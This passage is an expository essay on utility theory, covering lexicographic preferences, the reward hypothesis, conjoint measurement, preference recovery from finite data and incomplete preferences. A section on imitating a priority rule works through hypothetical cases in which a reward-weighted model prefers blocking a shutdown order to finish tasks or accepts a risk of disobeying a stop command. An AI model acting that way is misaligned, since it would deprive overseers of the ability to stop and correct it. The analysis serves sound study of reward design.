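If she instead rejects every chance of a crash, there is no break-even probability. With a crash as the worst outcome, a lottery between tonight and a crash is worse than arriving next week whenever the probability of arriving tonight is below 1, and better when it is exactly 1. So p* is 1 for all four arrivals, and using it as the utility would make them equally good, although she ranks them strictly.

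The usual defence of the Archimedean condition is that people who call a life priceless still accept a small risk of dying when they drive across town to save a few euros. This is good evidence that many people don't treat death as infinitely worse than a small expense. It is weaker evidence about what they would endorse, because drivers may not think about the risk.

### Vectors in place of single numbers

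Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that when preferences over lotteries satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity, we can represent them by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single number. A lottery's list is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' lists, and we compare two lists lexicographically, by the first position where they differ. Shakerinava and colleagues restate the theorem and include which changes to the lists preserve the ranking. At any position, we can multiply the numbers in every list by the same positive factor, add the same constant to them, or add a fixed multiple of the number at an earlier position. The last change preserves the ranking because later numbers matter only when the earlier ones tie.

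Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the lists are. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a case where two numbers are enough. They assume one "unsafe" outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe lottery, and they assume continuity among the safe lotteries. The unsafe outcome then gets (−1, 0), and a safe outcome with ordinary utility v gets (0, v). A lottery's first number is minus its probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second number ranks lotteries for which that probability is the same.

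The traveller who rejects every chance of a crash scores a flight tonight with a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing as (−0.0000001, 0.9999999) and a crash-free journey that arrives next week as (0, 0), so she prefers the slower journey. She would still prefer it if the flight's chance of crashing were one in a trillion. Real options nearly always differ at least slightly in their risk of disaster, so someone who followed this rule literally would hardly ever use the second number. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that cases where goals can't be traded off "may be less common in practice".

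Hans Hahn proved a more general result in 1907 about quantities that we can add, subtract and compare. Two positive quantities belong to the same class if enough copies of either one exceed the other. If there is only one class, the quantities are Archimedean, and a theorem that Otto Hölder published in 1901 allows us to represent them as real numbers. Hahn's embedding theorem covers any number of classes. It represents each quantity with one real number for each class, though most of these numbers may be zero, and we compare two quantities at the highest class where their numbers differ. Differences in utility behave like this if we can add them. A minute of travel time and a euro, for example, would belong to different classes for the assistant that always takes the shorter flight.

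In *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms* (1974), Louis Narens studied quantities such as length, which we can measure by laying rods end to end. He proved that they still have numerical representations without the Archimedean axiom, using extensions of the real numbers that contain infinite and infinitesimal numbers. One of his reasons for dropping the axiom was that observations can hardly ever verify it, since it is about what happens after arbitrarily many steps.

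### Continuity and the reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of these rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

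We can treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over *histories*, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and we can define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the history's utility. This proves a version of the reward hypothesis, but computing such a reward may require a complete record of the past.

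Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. They prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms exactly when a reward r and a discount factor γ exist such that the utility of step t followed by history h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

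Their continuity axiom is the break-even condition from the proof above. They illustrate it by asking how to weight a coin so that flipping it for an apple or chocolate is exactly as good as getting a banana. No such weighting exists for a goal under which no amount of time saved justifies any risk to a passenger, so their theorem does not cover that goal. The theorem gives conditions under which the hypothesis holds, but does not show whether all goals satisfy them.

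*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward captures the task. This can happen even when no outcome is infinitely better than another. Suppose an agent must turn left or right at each of two junctions, and the goal is to turn different ways at the two. If each turn earns its own reward, then left–right and right–left together earn the same total as left–left and right–right together, so the first two routes can't both earn more than the last two. A reward that depended on the whole route could express this goal. Bowling and colleagues trace a similar example to a violation of their fifth axiom.

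### Alexander's Archimedean trap

Alexander argues that real-valued rewards are too restrictive to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He imagines an agent that earns rewards for composing songs. Suppose there is an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and another song that is significantly more beautiful than all of them. If "significantly" means a reward at least r higher, for some fixed positive r, the rewards for the series must eventually exceed any number, so they can't all stay below the reward for the best song.

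For readers who doubt that beauty works like this, he offers theories of arithmetic as another example. There is an endless series of theories, each proving the consistency of the one before, and a further theory that proves the consistency of all of them. An AGI could at least attempt to write strong theories. He concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards probably won't lead to an AGI.

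The proof is correct, but it depends on the fixed gap r. Without that requirement, rewards of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the series, and 1 for the best song, put every song in the right order. Alexander notes that rewards with shrinking gaps are possible and describes them as a law of diminishing returns. They are misleading only if each improvement is worth at least some fixed amount, which an ordering of theories by strength doesn't imply. In practice, though, a standard 64-bit floating-point number can't distinguish 1 − 1/2ⁿ from 1 once n reaches 54, so the agent would soon stop seeing any improvement.

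He also considers the reply that a large finite reward is a good enough substitute for an infinite one. Pressing a red button always earns 1. A blue button pays an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on the others. An agent that values the infinite rewards correctly should keep pressing blue. If the designer replaces each infinite reward with 1,000,000, an agent that maximises the rewards will eventually switch to red. After press 1,048,576, the next blue payment is another 1,048,576 presses away, and pressing red that many times would earn more than the 1,000,000 from blue.

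This is a good objection to any fixed substitute when the task has no end. If the designer knows that the agent will press buttons at most N times, a reward larger than N is enough. The designer could also make the rewards grow as the gaps between them grow. Alexander replies that this amounts to writing the right answer into the rewards, which is possible only because the example is so simple.

The step from tasks to training is the least convincing. An agent may be able to work on a problem about infinite quantities without receiving infinite rewards. For example, a designer could show it pairs of theories and give it one point whenever it identifies the stronger one. These ordinary rewards could teach it to compare theories whose strengths real numbers can't represent. Alexander's argument shows that some goals have no faithful real-valued reward, which is a narrower conclusion than the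 one about AGI.

Alexander suggests two alternatives to real-valued rewards. An agent could learn from comparisons ("this song is better than that one"), although the problem returns if the designer then fits a real-valued reward to them. Or the rewards could come from a larger number system, such as the formal Laurent series, which are sums of multiples of powers of an infinitesimal ε. As with Hahn's classes, the coefficient of 1/ε takes priority over the ordinary number, which takes priority over the coefficient of ε. Alexander thinks these series would handle a single infinitely bad event, such as the death of a patient, but not every task he has in mind. He considers the surreal numbers, a far larger system, the most promising, but hesitates to call them practical.

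### Imitating a priority rule with a large weight

Companies do write priority rules for AI systems. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the models must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, and that Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

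The rule "control first, then the task" is lexicographic if it is read as a strict order of priority. But over finitely many options, a weighted sum can produce the same ranking. Let U = Wc + t, where c is an option's control score and t is its task score. Let d be the smallest difference between two unequal control scores, and T the largest difference between two task scores. If W is greater than T/d, then U ranks the options exactly as the priority rule does. A higher control score adds at least Wd to U, which is more than T, so no difference in task scores can outweigh it. When two options have equal control scores, U ranks them by their task scores.

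For example, let the control score be 1 if the model obeys an order to stop and 0 if it doesn't, and let task scores run from 0 to 100. A weight of 101 on the control score is enough to outweigh any difference in task scores.

| Action | Control | Task | 101 × control + task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when told, leaving a partial result | 1 | 40 | 141 |
| Stop when told and discard the work | 1 | 0 | 101 |
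| Block the shutdown and finish | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The imitation fails if task scores can exceed the range the designer planned for. If blocking the shutdown let the model finish two tasks worth 100 points each, that option would score 200 and rank highest. The blue-button example has the same weakness, because its ordinary rewards could add up without limit.

It also fails when actions have uncertain effects. Suppose the model can stop for certain with 40 task points, or choose a plan that earns 100 but carries a probability ε of disobeying the order to stop. With a weight of 101 on obedience, the plan's expected score is 101(1 − ε) + 100, which is greater than the 141 for stopping whenever ε is below 60/101. So although this weight reproduces the priority rule when outcomes are certain, the model would accept a 59% risk of disobedience to gain 60 task points. For the model to reject the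 plan at every risk above one in a million, the weight would have to be at least 60 million. No finite weight makes the model reject it at every positive risk, because that would violate the Archimedean condition.

Very large weights also cause rounding errors. In 32-bit floating point, a common number format in machine learning, adding one task point to a score of 100 million leaves the score unchanged. The model would then be indifferent between options that the priority rule ranks by their task scores.

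Shakerinava and colleagues compare the two methods on a path-planning problem, where an agent must reach a target near an unsafe region. In their example, an agent that minimises path length plus a weighted penalty for risk cuts through the unsafe region, while one that gives safety strict priority goes around it. They add that a single reward may still suffice for a specific task when the environment is known and doesn't change. A designer can then work out how large the weight has to be.

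Some designers prefer to set a limit on risk and maximise task performance within it. This avoids the extreme caution of a strict priority rule, but Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of disobedience. Plan A has no risk and earns 40 points, while plan B has a 2% risk and earns 100, so the rule selects A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the model carries out its plan or does nothing, which earns no points and carries no risk. B's risk falls to 1%, which is within the limit, and its expected score is 50, compared with 20 for A. The rule now selects B, although the coin flip affects both plans equally.

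## How solvability makes differences measurable, and what finite data can test

The von Neumann–Morgenstern method uses probabilities to measure how much better one outcome is than another. If options have two features, such as a fare and a flight time, we can instead measure differences in one feature without lotteries, by how much of the other a person would trade for them. *Additive conjoint measurement* is the theory of when this works. Gerard Debreu developed it in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed it independently in 1964. The aim is to find a scale f for fares and a scale g for flight times such that one flight is at least as good as another exactly when its sum f + g is at least as large.

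Psychologists wanted such a theory because nobody knew how to combine two sensations or two preferences the way physicists lay rods end to end to measure length. A commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the problem for eight years, and in 1940 a majority declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible because psychologists had no such operation (Narens and Luce, 1986, *Measurement*). Conjoint measurement showed that trade-offs could be used instead.

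### A ruler made of trade-offs

Suppose a ten-hour flight costs €300. We ask a traveller how short a €340 flight would have to be for her to like both equally, and she says nine hours. We then ask the same question about a nine-hour flight at €300, and she says 7.5 hours. For a 7.5-hour flight at €300, she says five hours.

If f and g exist, her first answer means that f(300) + g(10) = f(340) + g(9). We can rearrange this as

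g(9) − g(10) = f(300) − f(340).

The right-hand side, the value of paying €300 instead of €340, is the same for all three answers. So the times 10, 9, 7.5 and 5 hours are equally spaced in value and form a standard sequence. If we set g(10) to 0 and use the €40 rise as the unit, we get the following scale.

| Flight at €300 | Equally good flight at €340 | Hours saved | g of the shorter time |
|---|---|---|---|
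| 10 hours | 9 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 9 hours | 7.5 hours | 1.5 | 2 |
| 7.5 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 | 3 |

Each step has the same value to her, though the steps cover different numbers of hours. She values cutting a 10-hour flight by 1 hour as much as cutting a 7.5-hour flight by 2.5 hours.

Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, work through a similar case, in which a student with little money wants to buy a sports car. They hold the price difference at €16,500 against €17,500 and imagine his answers about acceleration times. In these answers, an improvement from 31 to 30 seconds is worth no more to him than one from 28.9 to 28.7. We couldn't have guessed from the units that his steps would shrink towards the fast end of the scale, or that the traveller's would grow as flights get shorter.

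We can also use time to measure fares. Suppose the traveller finds a ten-hour flight at €340 exactly as good as a nine-hour flight at €370. The €30 rise from €340 to €370 is then worth one unit, the same as the €40 rise from €300 to €340. We never ask the traveller whether time is more important than money. Bouyssou and colleagues call asking this a common but critical mistake, because the question has no answer until we say how much time and how much money.

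The ruler can run out of marks in two ways. The next mark after five hours would be a flight time that made a €340 flight as good as a five-hour flight at €300. If no plane can cover the route in less than 4.5 hours, there may be no such time. *Unrestricted solvability* requires that an exact match always exist, which is often too strong an assumption. Narens and Luce give the example of loudness, which depends on both the intensity and the frequency of a tone. Because of the limits of human hearing, we can't always match the loudness of one tone by adjusting only the frequency of another.

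*Restricted solvability* requires an exact match only when some options are better than the target and others are worse. If one flight time makes the €340 flight better than the target and another makes it worse, some flight time must make it exactly as good. This weaker condition is enough for the main theorem, even though the traveller's ruler ends at five hours.

A gap in the middle is a more serious problem. Suppose airlines sell only ten-hour, eight-hour and five-hour flights. Compared with a ten-hour flight at €300, an eight-hour flight at €340 is better and a ten-hour flight at €340 is worse. No flight lasts between eight and ten hours, so the construction stops before its first mark. We learn that saving those two hours is worth more than €40, but not how much more.

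### What makes the scales add up

So far we have assumed that f and g exist. For them to exist, the traveller's ranking must be complete and transitive and satisfy two further conditions.

*Independence* requires that when two flights share a fare or a flight time, her preference between them doesn't depend on the shared value. If she prefers a €300 flight to a €340 flight when both take nine hours, she must also prefer it when both take five. (The independence axiom for lotteries is a different condition, about mixing in a third lottery.) Bouyssou and colleagues describe a planner who violates independence by judging each work schedule by its worst-satisfied constraint. Suppose two schedules both satisfy the first constraint to degree 0.6, and satisfy the second to degrees 0.5 and 0.7. The planner prefers the schedule with 0.7. If the shared degree falls to 0.3, the first constraint becomes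 the worst-satisfied in both schedules, and the planner is indifferent.

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, explain independence with a graph of preference against flight time, with one curve for each fare. Independence means that the curves don't cross. An additive utility also requires that we can make the curves parallel by stretching the axes.

The extra condition is *double cancellation*. For fares a, b and c and times p, q and r, it requires that

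if (a, q) ≽ (b, p) and (b, r) ≽ (c, q), then (a, r) ≽ (c, p).

If we write each preference as an inequality between sums and add the two inequalities, f(b) and g(q) appear on both sides and cancel. The version for ties is known as the Thomsen condition. The traveller has already told us that

- a nine-hour flight at €300 is as good as a 7.5-hour flight at €340;
- a ten-hour flight at €340 is as good as a nine-hour flight at €370.

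So a ten-hour flight at €300 must be as good as a 7.5-hour flight at €370. If the first fare rise is worth going from 9 hours to 7.5, and the second is worth going from 10 to 9, then both rises together are worth going from 10 to 7.5. If she doesn't find the two flights equally good, no sum of scales f and g can represent her preferences.

Bouyssou and colleagues state the main theorem for two features, assuming restricted solvability and that both features affect the ranking. An additive utility then exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean condition. With three or more features that affect the ranking, such as fare, time and number of stops, the Thomsen condition follows from the other conditions if independence holds for groups of features as well as for single ones.

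The proof can draw on Hölder's theorem, which assigns real numbers to Archimedean quantities that can be combined the way rods can be laid end to end. The number for a combined object is the sum of the numbers for its parts. To measure a rod, we count how many copies of a smaller rod fit into it, then repeat the count with smaller and smaller rods. The numbers are fixed once we choose a unit.

David Krantz in 1964 and Eric Holman in 1971 showed how to construct an addition from trade-offs, even though preferences can't be laid end to end like rods. Holman's version adds intervals on a single feature. To add the improvement from 10 to 9 hours to itself, we first find the fare rise that offsets it, from €300 to €340. We then find the improvement, starting from 9 hours, that offsets the same fare rise, and arrive at 7.5 hours. The sum is therefore the improvement from 10 to 7.5 hours. Narens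 and Luce point out that this addition is associative, meaning the grouping of terms doesn't matter, exactly when the Thomsen condition holds. Hölder's theorem then lets us assign numbers to the intervals.

Like lottery utilities, the resulting scales are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Each scale can have its own zero, but f and g must share a unit. Going from 10 to 7.5 hours is worth twice as much as going from 10 to 9, whatever zeros and unit we choose.

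This uniqueness depends on choosing to add the contributions of fare and time. The function e^(f+g) ranks flights the same way but multiplies the contributions, so its equal steps are equal ratios. Narens and Luce note that physicists usually prefer the multiplicative form and social scientists the additive one. The traveller's answers show which improvements match, and those matches are the same in both forms.

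For the same reason, a utility function built from lotteries may differ from one built from trade-offs. Both must rank the flights in the same order, but for someone who dislikes risk, the function from lotteries may rise more slowly at the top. Anyone who claims that one difference is twice another should therefore say which method they used.

### Which axioms could an experiment refute?

Narens and Luce separate *necessary* axioms, which must hold if an additive utility exists, from *structural* ones, which restrict the theory to convenient sets of options. Whether finitely many answers could refute an axiom is a separate question.

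| Condition | Does an additive utility require it? | Can finitely many answers refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Yes | Yes |
| Double cancellation | Yes | Yes |
| Archimedean condition | Yes | No |
| Restricted solvability | No | Only if we can check every option |

Three accurate answers are enough to violate double cancellation. If the answers are noisy, testing the condition requires repeated questions and statistics, but the condition still makes a definite prediction that could turn out false.

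Finite data cannot test the Archimedean condition, by contrast. Suppose a traveller will pay €1 to save a minute, then €2, and so on, and is still willing to go higher after €1,000. A minute may be worth infinitely more to her than a euro, or it may be worth some finite amount above €1,000. Asking about larger sums could raise that figure but could never show that the value is infinite. A standard sequence on a finite set of options always ends, so finite data satisfy the condition trivially. Luce and Suppes therefore call it "not directly testable".

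Solvability is an assumption about which options exist. The airline that sells only ten-, eight- and five-hour flights violates it, yet a traveller choosing among those flights may have an additive utility. A gap in the timetable is therefore not evidence about her preferences. If flight times can vary continuously, we can't establish that there is a gap, because the matching time may be one we haven't tried.

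Solvability and the Archimedean condition together make independence and double cancellation sufficient for an additive utility. On a finite set with gaps, those two conditions aren't sufficient, because longer combinations of choices may still contradict each other. Solvability thus lets an experimenter test two simple conditions instead of a long list, but only if the required options exist. It also provides the exact matches needed to measure differences in utility rather than just rank the options.

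### Finite data as a system of inequalities

Without solvability, we can treat the problem as algebra. We assign an unknown number to each fare and each flight time. Each strict preference gives an inequality between two sums, and each tie gives an equation. Any solution of this system is an additive utility for the data.

Such a system has no solution exactly when some of its lines add up to a contradiction. Suppose a traveller makes these three choices:

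| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| €300, 9 hours | €340, 7.5 hours |
| €340, 10 hours | €370, 9 hours |
| €370, 7.5 hours | €300, 10 hours |

The six flights are all different, so the choices contain no cycle and an ordinary utility function can represent them. But no additive utility fits, because each fare and each time appears once in the left column and once in the right. Adding the three inequalities therefore gives the same total on both sides, when the left total should be larger.

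Dana Scott turned this idea into a complete test in 1964. Under his *cancellation conditions*, a list of preferences and ties, with repeats allowed, can't contain a strict preference if every feature value appears equally often on both sides. *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability* (Narens, 1974) restates the result that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient for finite sets. They don't require solvability, an Archimedean axiom, or a complete ranking. Checking the conditions one by one would be tedious, but a linear-programming solver can find either a solution or a contradiction directly.

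The same method works for other kinds of utility. The independence axiom for lotteries needs mixtures, which a finite set of options may not contain. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) uses a cancellation axiom instead. If the options have no features to combine, this axiom only requires that preferences be transitive and that every option be as good as itself.

The price of this generality is that the solution is rarely unique. Consider again the airline with flights of 10, 8 and 5 hours, each at €300 or €340. Suppose we know the traveller's complete ranking of the six flights, best first:

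1. €300, 5 hours
2. €340, 5 hours
3. €300, 8 hours
4. €340, 8 hours
5. €300, 10 hours
6. €340, 10 hours

Let the €40 difference be worth one unit. The second flight beats the third, so going from 8 to 5 hours is worth more than one unit. The fourth beats the fifth, so going from 10 to 8 hours is also worth more than one unit. The ranking implies nothing else about the two steps, so the first step could be worth 2 units and the second 100, or the other way round. The ranking already covers every pair of these flights, so further comparisons among them can't settle which step matters more.

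Adding nine-hour and 7.5-hour flights restores the traveller's ruler. Cutting the flight from 10 hours to 8 must then be worth between 1 and 2 units, and the two steps together must be worth exactly 3. Narens proves more generally that certain infinite sets of options with unique scales are limits of finite sets, and that the representation becomes "more unique" as options are added.

Some finite sets do have a unique scale, and *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies which ones. The times 10, 9, 7.5 and 5 hours at two fares are an example, because the three exact ties fix every step. But a questionnaire that forces a choice between two options doesn't record ties.

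### Two lottery questions and an interval

Finite data put bounds on a lottery utility in the same way. Let arriving tonight have utility 1 and arriving next week utility 0. To estimate the utility u of arriving in three days, we ask the traveller two questions.

1. Would she rather arrive in three days for certain, or have a 20% chance of arriving tonight and otherwise arrive next week? She chooses three days, so u is at least 0.2.
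2. What if the chance of arriving tonight is 40%? She chooses the lottery, so u is at most 0.4.

Every number from 0.2 to 0.4 fits her answers. We can halve the interval by asking about a 30% chance, and ten halvings would reduce its width from 0.2 to about 0.0002. But no finite number of choices reduces the interval to a single point unless she reports an exact tie.

Reporting the midpoint, 0.3, as her utility would imply that arriving in three days is better than a 29% chance of arriving tonight and worse than a 31% chance, but her answers support neither claim.

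Her answers do settle some questions we haven't asked. Suppose she would take a 10% chance of arriving tonight over arriving in three days. Then u would be at most 0.1, which contradicts her first answer, so she must prefer arriving in three days. Either answer about a 30% chance would be consistent with what she has told us, so that comparison remains open.

The economist Hal Varian proposed this test in 1982 for choices among bundles of goods. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) applies it to convex preferences, under which a blend of two options is never worse than both. A preference for x over y follows from the data exactly when adding the opposite preference makes the data inconsistent.

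What her answers imply depends on the theory we assume. The conclusion about the 10% chance needs only the assumption that she prefers better odds. Predictions about lotteries with three possible prizes would also rely on probability-weighted averages of utility. When the utilities of several outcomes are unknown, their possible values form a region, and her answers and the theory together imply exactly those comparisons on which every utility function in the region agrees.

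### When more data pin down one preference

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) studies when asking more questions will close any gap. In its setup, an experimenter, Alice, shows her subject, Bob, pairs of options and asks him to pick one from each. If Bob chooses x over y, Alice learns only that he finds x at least as good as y, since he may have been indifferent. She could therefore explain any data by supposing that he is indifferent between all the options, so she needs to restrict the preferences she considers.

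Even a reasonable-looking restriction can fail. Suppose the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and Bob prefers larger ones. Alice asks about many pairs but never about 0 itself. A utility function could fit all of Bob's answers while giving 0 the same value as 1, falling to its minimum just below the smallest number she has asked about, and then rising steadily until 1. If she asks about smaller numbers, a similar function with its minimum closer to 0 can fit those answers too, so she never learns that 0 is Bob's worst option.

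Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018), in *Preference Identification*, had already shown that the problem is general. Whatever Bob's preference, Alice can find a series of preferences that fit her growing data perfectly and yet approach total indifference. If she could see his preferences over all the fractions between 0 and 1, continuity would determine his preferences over the remaining numbers in that range. With finitely many answers, continuity is too weak to do this, because a continuous function can still change abruptly between any two observations.

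The later paper proves that three main conditions solve the problem, given a well-behaved space of options:

- **Local strictness.** If x is at least as good as y, there are options as close as we like to x and y for which the preference is strict. This rules out thick bands of ties, such as those of the coffee drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar.
- **A closed class.** If a series of preferences in the class approaches a limit, the limit is also in the class.
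- **Exhaustive questions.** The options in the experiment come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and Alice eventually asks about every pair of them.

Any preferences from the class that fit the growing data then approach the same preference. The misleading functions in the example approach a preference in which 0 is as good as every other number. That limit isn't locally strict, so the class of all locally strict preferences isn't closed. One way to get a closed class is to limit how steeply utility can rise. In an example about consumption over time, Chambers and colleagues assume upper and lower bounds on the value of each extra unit. Bounds like these would rule out the plunge, but Alice would have to assume them because Bob's answers don't provide them.

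The theorem doesn't assume transitive preferences, so the data may single out a preference that has no utility function, unless Alice considers only preferences that have one.

If Bob also makes mistakes, Alice can choose the preference in her class that contradicts the fewest of his choices. This estimate approaches his true preference if she draws the options at random and almost never draws two he likes equally, and if he is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. She doesn't need to know how often he errs.

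Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering a preference. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives a simple example. If v represents Bob's preference, so does a constant plus v/k for every positive k. As k grows, these functions flatten out, and their limit represents total indifference instead of Bob's preference. This can happen even when the utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

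Their solution uses options that pay amounts of money in a fixed range, with probabilities that may depend on the state of the world. They set the utility of the lowest amount at 0 and of the highest at 1, and assume that Bob prefers more money to less. For a broad family of theories that includes expected utility, recovering his preference then also recovers his utility. Their 2018 paper explains why this approach is hard to extend to options such as school places. Everyone can agree that €20 is better than €10, but people need not rank schools the same way.

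The guarantees can also require a lot of data. One result covers noisy choices between options described by d numbers, given a known limit on how steeply utility can change. Halving the guaranteed error takes 4^d times as many choices, which is 64 times as many for three numbers and about a million times as many for ten. An experimenter who assumes a more specific form of utility may need far fewer.

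### Do outcomes described in text have the missing options?

Most studies of language models' preferences use a finite list of outcomes, each described in a sentence, and the list may not contain exact matches. Suppose a model prefers saving a library to repairing a bridge, and repairing a bridge to planting a park. To compare the two differences in value, we would need outcomes that balance them, as the nine-hour flight balanced the €40 rise. We could write more sentences, but no sentence is halfway between repairing a bridge and planting a park in the way that 9 is halfway between 8 and 10. Recovery from growing data faces the same obstacle, since the theorems rely on options that come arbitrarily close to one another.

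We could try to solve this by adding a number, such as a price, to each description. For example, we could ask whether the model would rather have the library saved at a cost of €50,000 or the bridge repaired for free. If some price balances the two outcomes, we can get very close to it, because we can adjust the price to the nearest cent. But no price will balance them for a respondent who gives one outcome absolute priority.

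Prices also need to satisfy independence, so an extra €1,000 must be worth the same to a person whether their house has just burned down or they have just won the lottery. For most people it isn't. With a language model, it is also unclear whose money is at stake. If the question says that the city pays, the answers may measure the value of money to the city.

Probabilities avoid some of these problems. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, any outcome between the best and the worst is exactly as good as some mixture of those two, so the set of options has no gaps. But this helps only if the respondent is sensitive to differences in probability. If a model gives the same answers for a 61% chance as for a 70% chance, the extra options don't narrow the estimate of its utility.

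Some quantities, such as the number of people who recover from a disease, come only in whole units, so an exact match might fall between 41 and 42 people. We then get a small interval instead of a point, which is harmless if each person adds little compared with the differences we want to measure. It is a more serious mistake to treat equal steps in quantity as equal steps in value. Outcomes with 10, 20 and 30 recoveries, like flights of 10, 9 and 8 hours, form a standard sequence only if each step balances the same difference in something else. So when researchers ask language models about outcomes graded by quantity, the quantities alone can establish the order of the outcomes but not the spacing between their values.

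Any of these methods can also produce strange questions. Bouyssou and colleagues acknowledge that clients may have to compare options that seem "artificial or unrealistic", but consider this acceptable if the range of each feature is realistic. That defence works for cars priced between €13,000 and €21,000, but is weaker for a choice between saving a library and a 37% chance of ending a war, where the respondent has little experience to draw on.

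In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) writes that AI evaluation "rarely engages with modern measurement theory" and calls for researchers to define their scales and state which transformations leave the meaning of a result unchanged. For utilities, this means explaining where the spacing between values comes from. It may come from exact matches, as in conjoint measurement, or, as in models of noisy choice, from an assumption about how often a respondent chooses the worse option. Some of these models also have their own solvability condition, which applies to choice probabilities.

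## Incomplete preferences over lotteries and sets of utility functions

A traveller's answers to two lottery questions put her utility for arriving in three days between 0.2 and 0.4. More questions might not narrow that interval, because she may never have settled how much she minds the wait. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules this out by assuming that preferences are complete. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern found it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealisation.

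Gaps also arise when several people have to make one choice together. Suppose Ann and Ben travel together. Both would rather arrive tonight than tomorrow, and tomorrow than next week. On a scale with tonight at 1 and next week at 0, tomorrow is worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben. As a couple, they count one option as at least as good as another only if both do.

They can book a flight that arrives tomorrow or buy a standby ticket that gets them there either tonight or next week. A "30% ticket" gives them a 30% chance of arriving tonight, so it is worth 0.3 to each of them.

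| Chance of arriving tonight | Ann prefers | Ben prefers | The couple prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Flight | Flight | Flight |
| 30% | Neither (tie) | Flight | Flight |
| Between 30% and 60% | Ticket | Flight | Neither (unranked) |
| 60% | Ticket | Neither (tie) | Ticket |
| Above 60% | Ticket | Ticket | Ticket |

### Aumann's one-way expected utility

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) gave the first systematic theory of such preferences. It keeps transitivity and independence and uses a weak continuity condition, under which a preference may disappear in the limit but not reverse. If lottery R is worse than every mixture of P and Q that contains some P, then R must not be better than Q itself.

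For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, Aumann obtained a one-way utility, a function whose average is higher for a preferred lottery and the same for two equally good ones. For Ann and Ben, any value for tomorrow strictly between 0.3 and 0.6 works. Ann's own value of 0.3 doesn't, because it makes the flight and the 30% ticket equal, but the couple strictly prefers the flight. A value of 0.5 works, but it also ranks the flight above a 40% ticket, although the couple doesn't rank those two.

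### The expected multi-utility theorem

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how a set of utility functions can represent the gaps as well. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates their theorem. With finitely many outcomes, it has three axioms:

- The preference is a preorder.
- Independence holds, so mixing in the same third lottery neither creates nor removes a weak preference.
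- If P₁ ≽ Q₁, P₂ ≽ Q₂ and so on, and the two sequences of lotteries converge to P and Q, then P ≽ Q.

A preference satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a set of utility functions such that P ≽ Q if and only if every function in the set gives P at least as high an average as Q.

The proof is geometrical. Swapping a 30% ticket for the flight changes the probabilities of arriving tonight, tomorrow and next week by (−0.3, 1, −0.7). Independence implies that the preference between two lotteries depends only on this change in probabilities, not on the starting lottery. To see why, suppose that P ≽ Q and that P − Q = P′ − Q′. Mixing each of P and Q equally with Q′ gives ½P + ½Q′ ≽ ½Q + ½Q′. Since P + Q′ = P′ + Q, the left side equals ½P′ + ½Q. Both sides now contain ½Q, and removing it gives P′ ≽ Q′.

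We can therefore put all the acceptable changes, those that lead to something at least as good, into one set C. Independence lets us scale a change up or down, and transitivity lets us add two changes together, so C is a *convex cone*. The third axiom implies that C includes its boundary.

For any change outside such a cone, we can draw a flat boundary through zero with the change on one side and all of C on the other. Each boundary corresponds to a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. Multiplying each outcome's change in probability by its utility and adding the results gives the change in average utility, which is at least zero exactly for changes on C's side of the boundary. A change is in C exactly when its change in average utility is at least zero for every such boundary.

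For Ann and Ben, C is a wedge with edges (−0.3, 1, −0.7) and (0.6, −1, 0.4). The second edge swaps the flight for a 60% ticket. All their preferences follow from these two edges. For example, adding the edges gives (0.3, 0, −0.3), so the couple prefers moving probability from next week to tonight.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preference. We can multiply a function by a positive number, add a constant to it, or expand the set with weighted averages and limits of its functions without changing the preference. Two sets represent the same preference exactly when these operations generate the same collection from both. If we fix the utility of tonight at 1 and next week at 0, the utility of tomorrow takes every value from 0.3 to 0.6 across the functions in Ann and Ben's collection.

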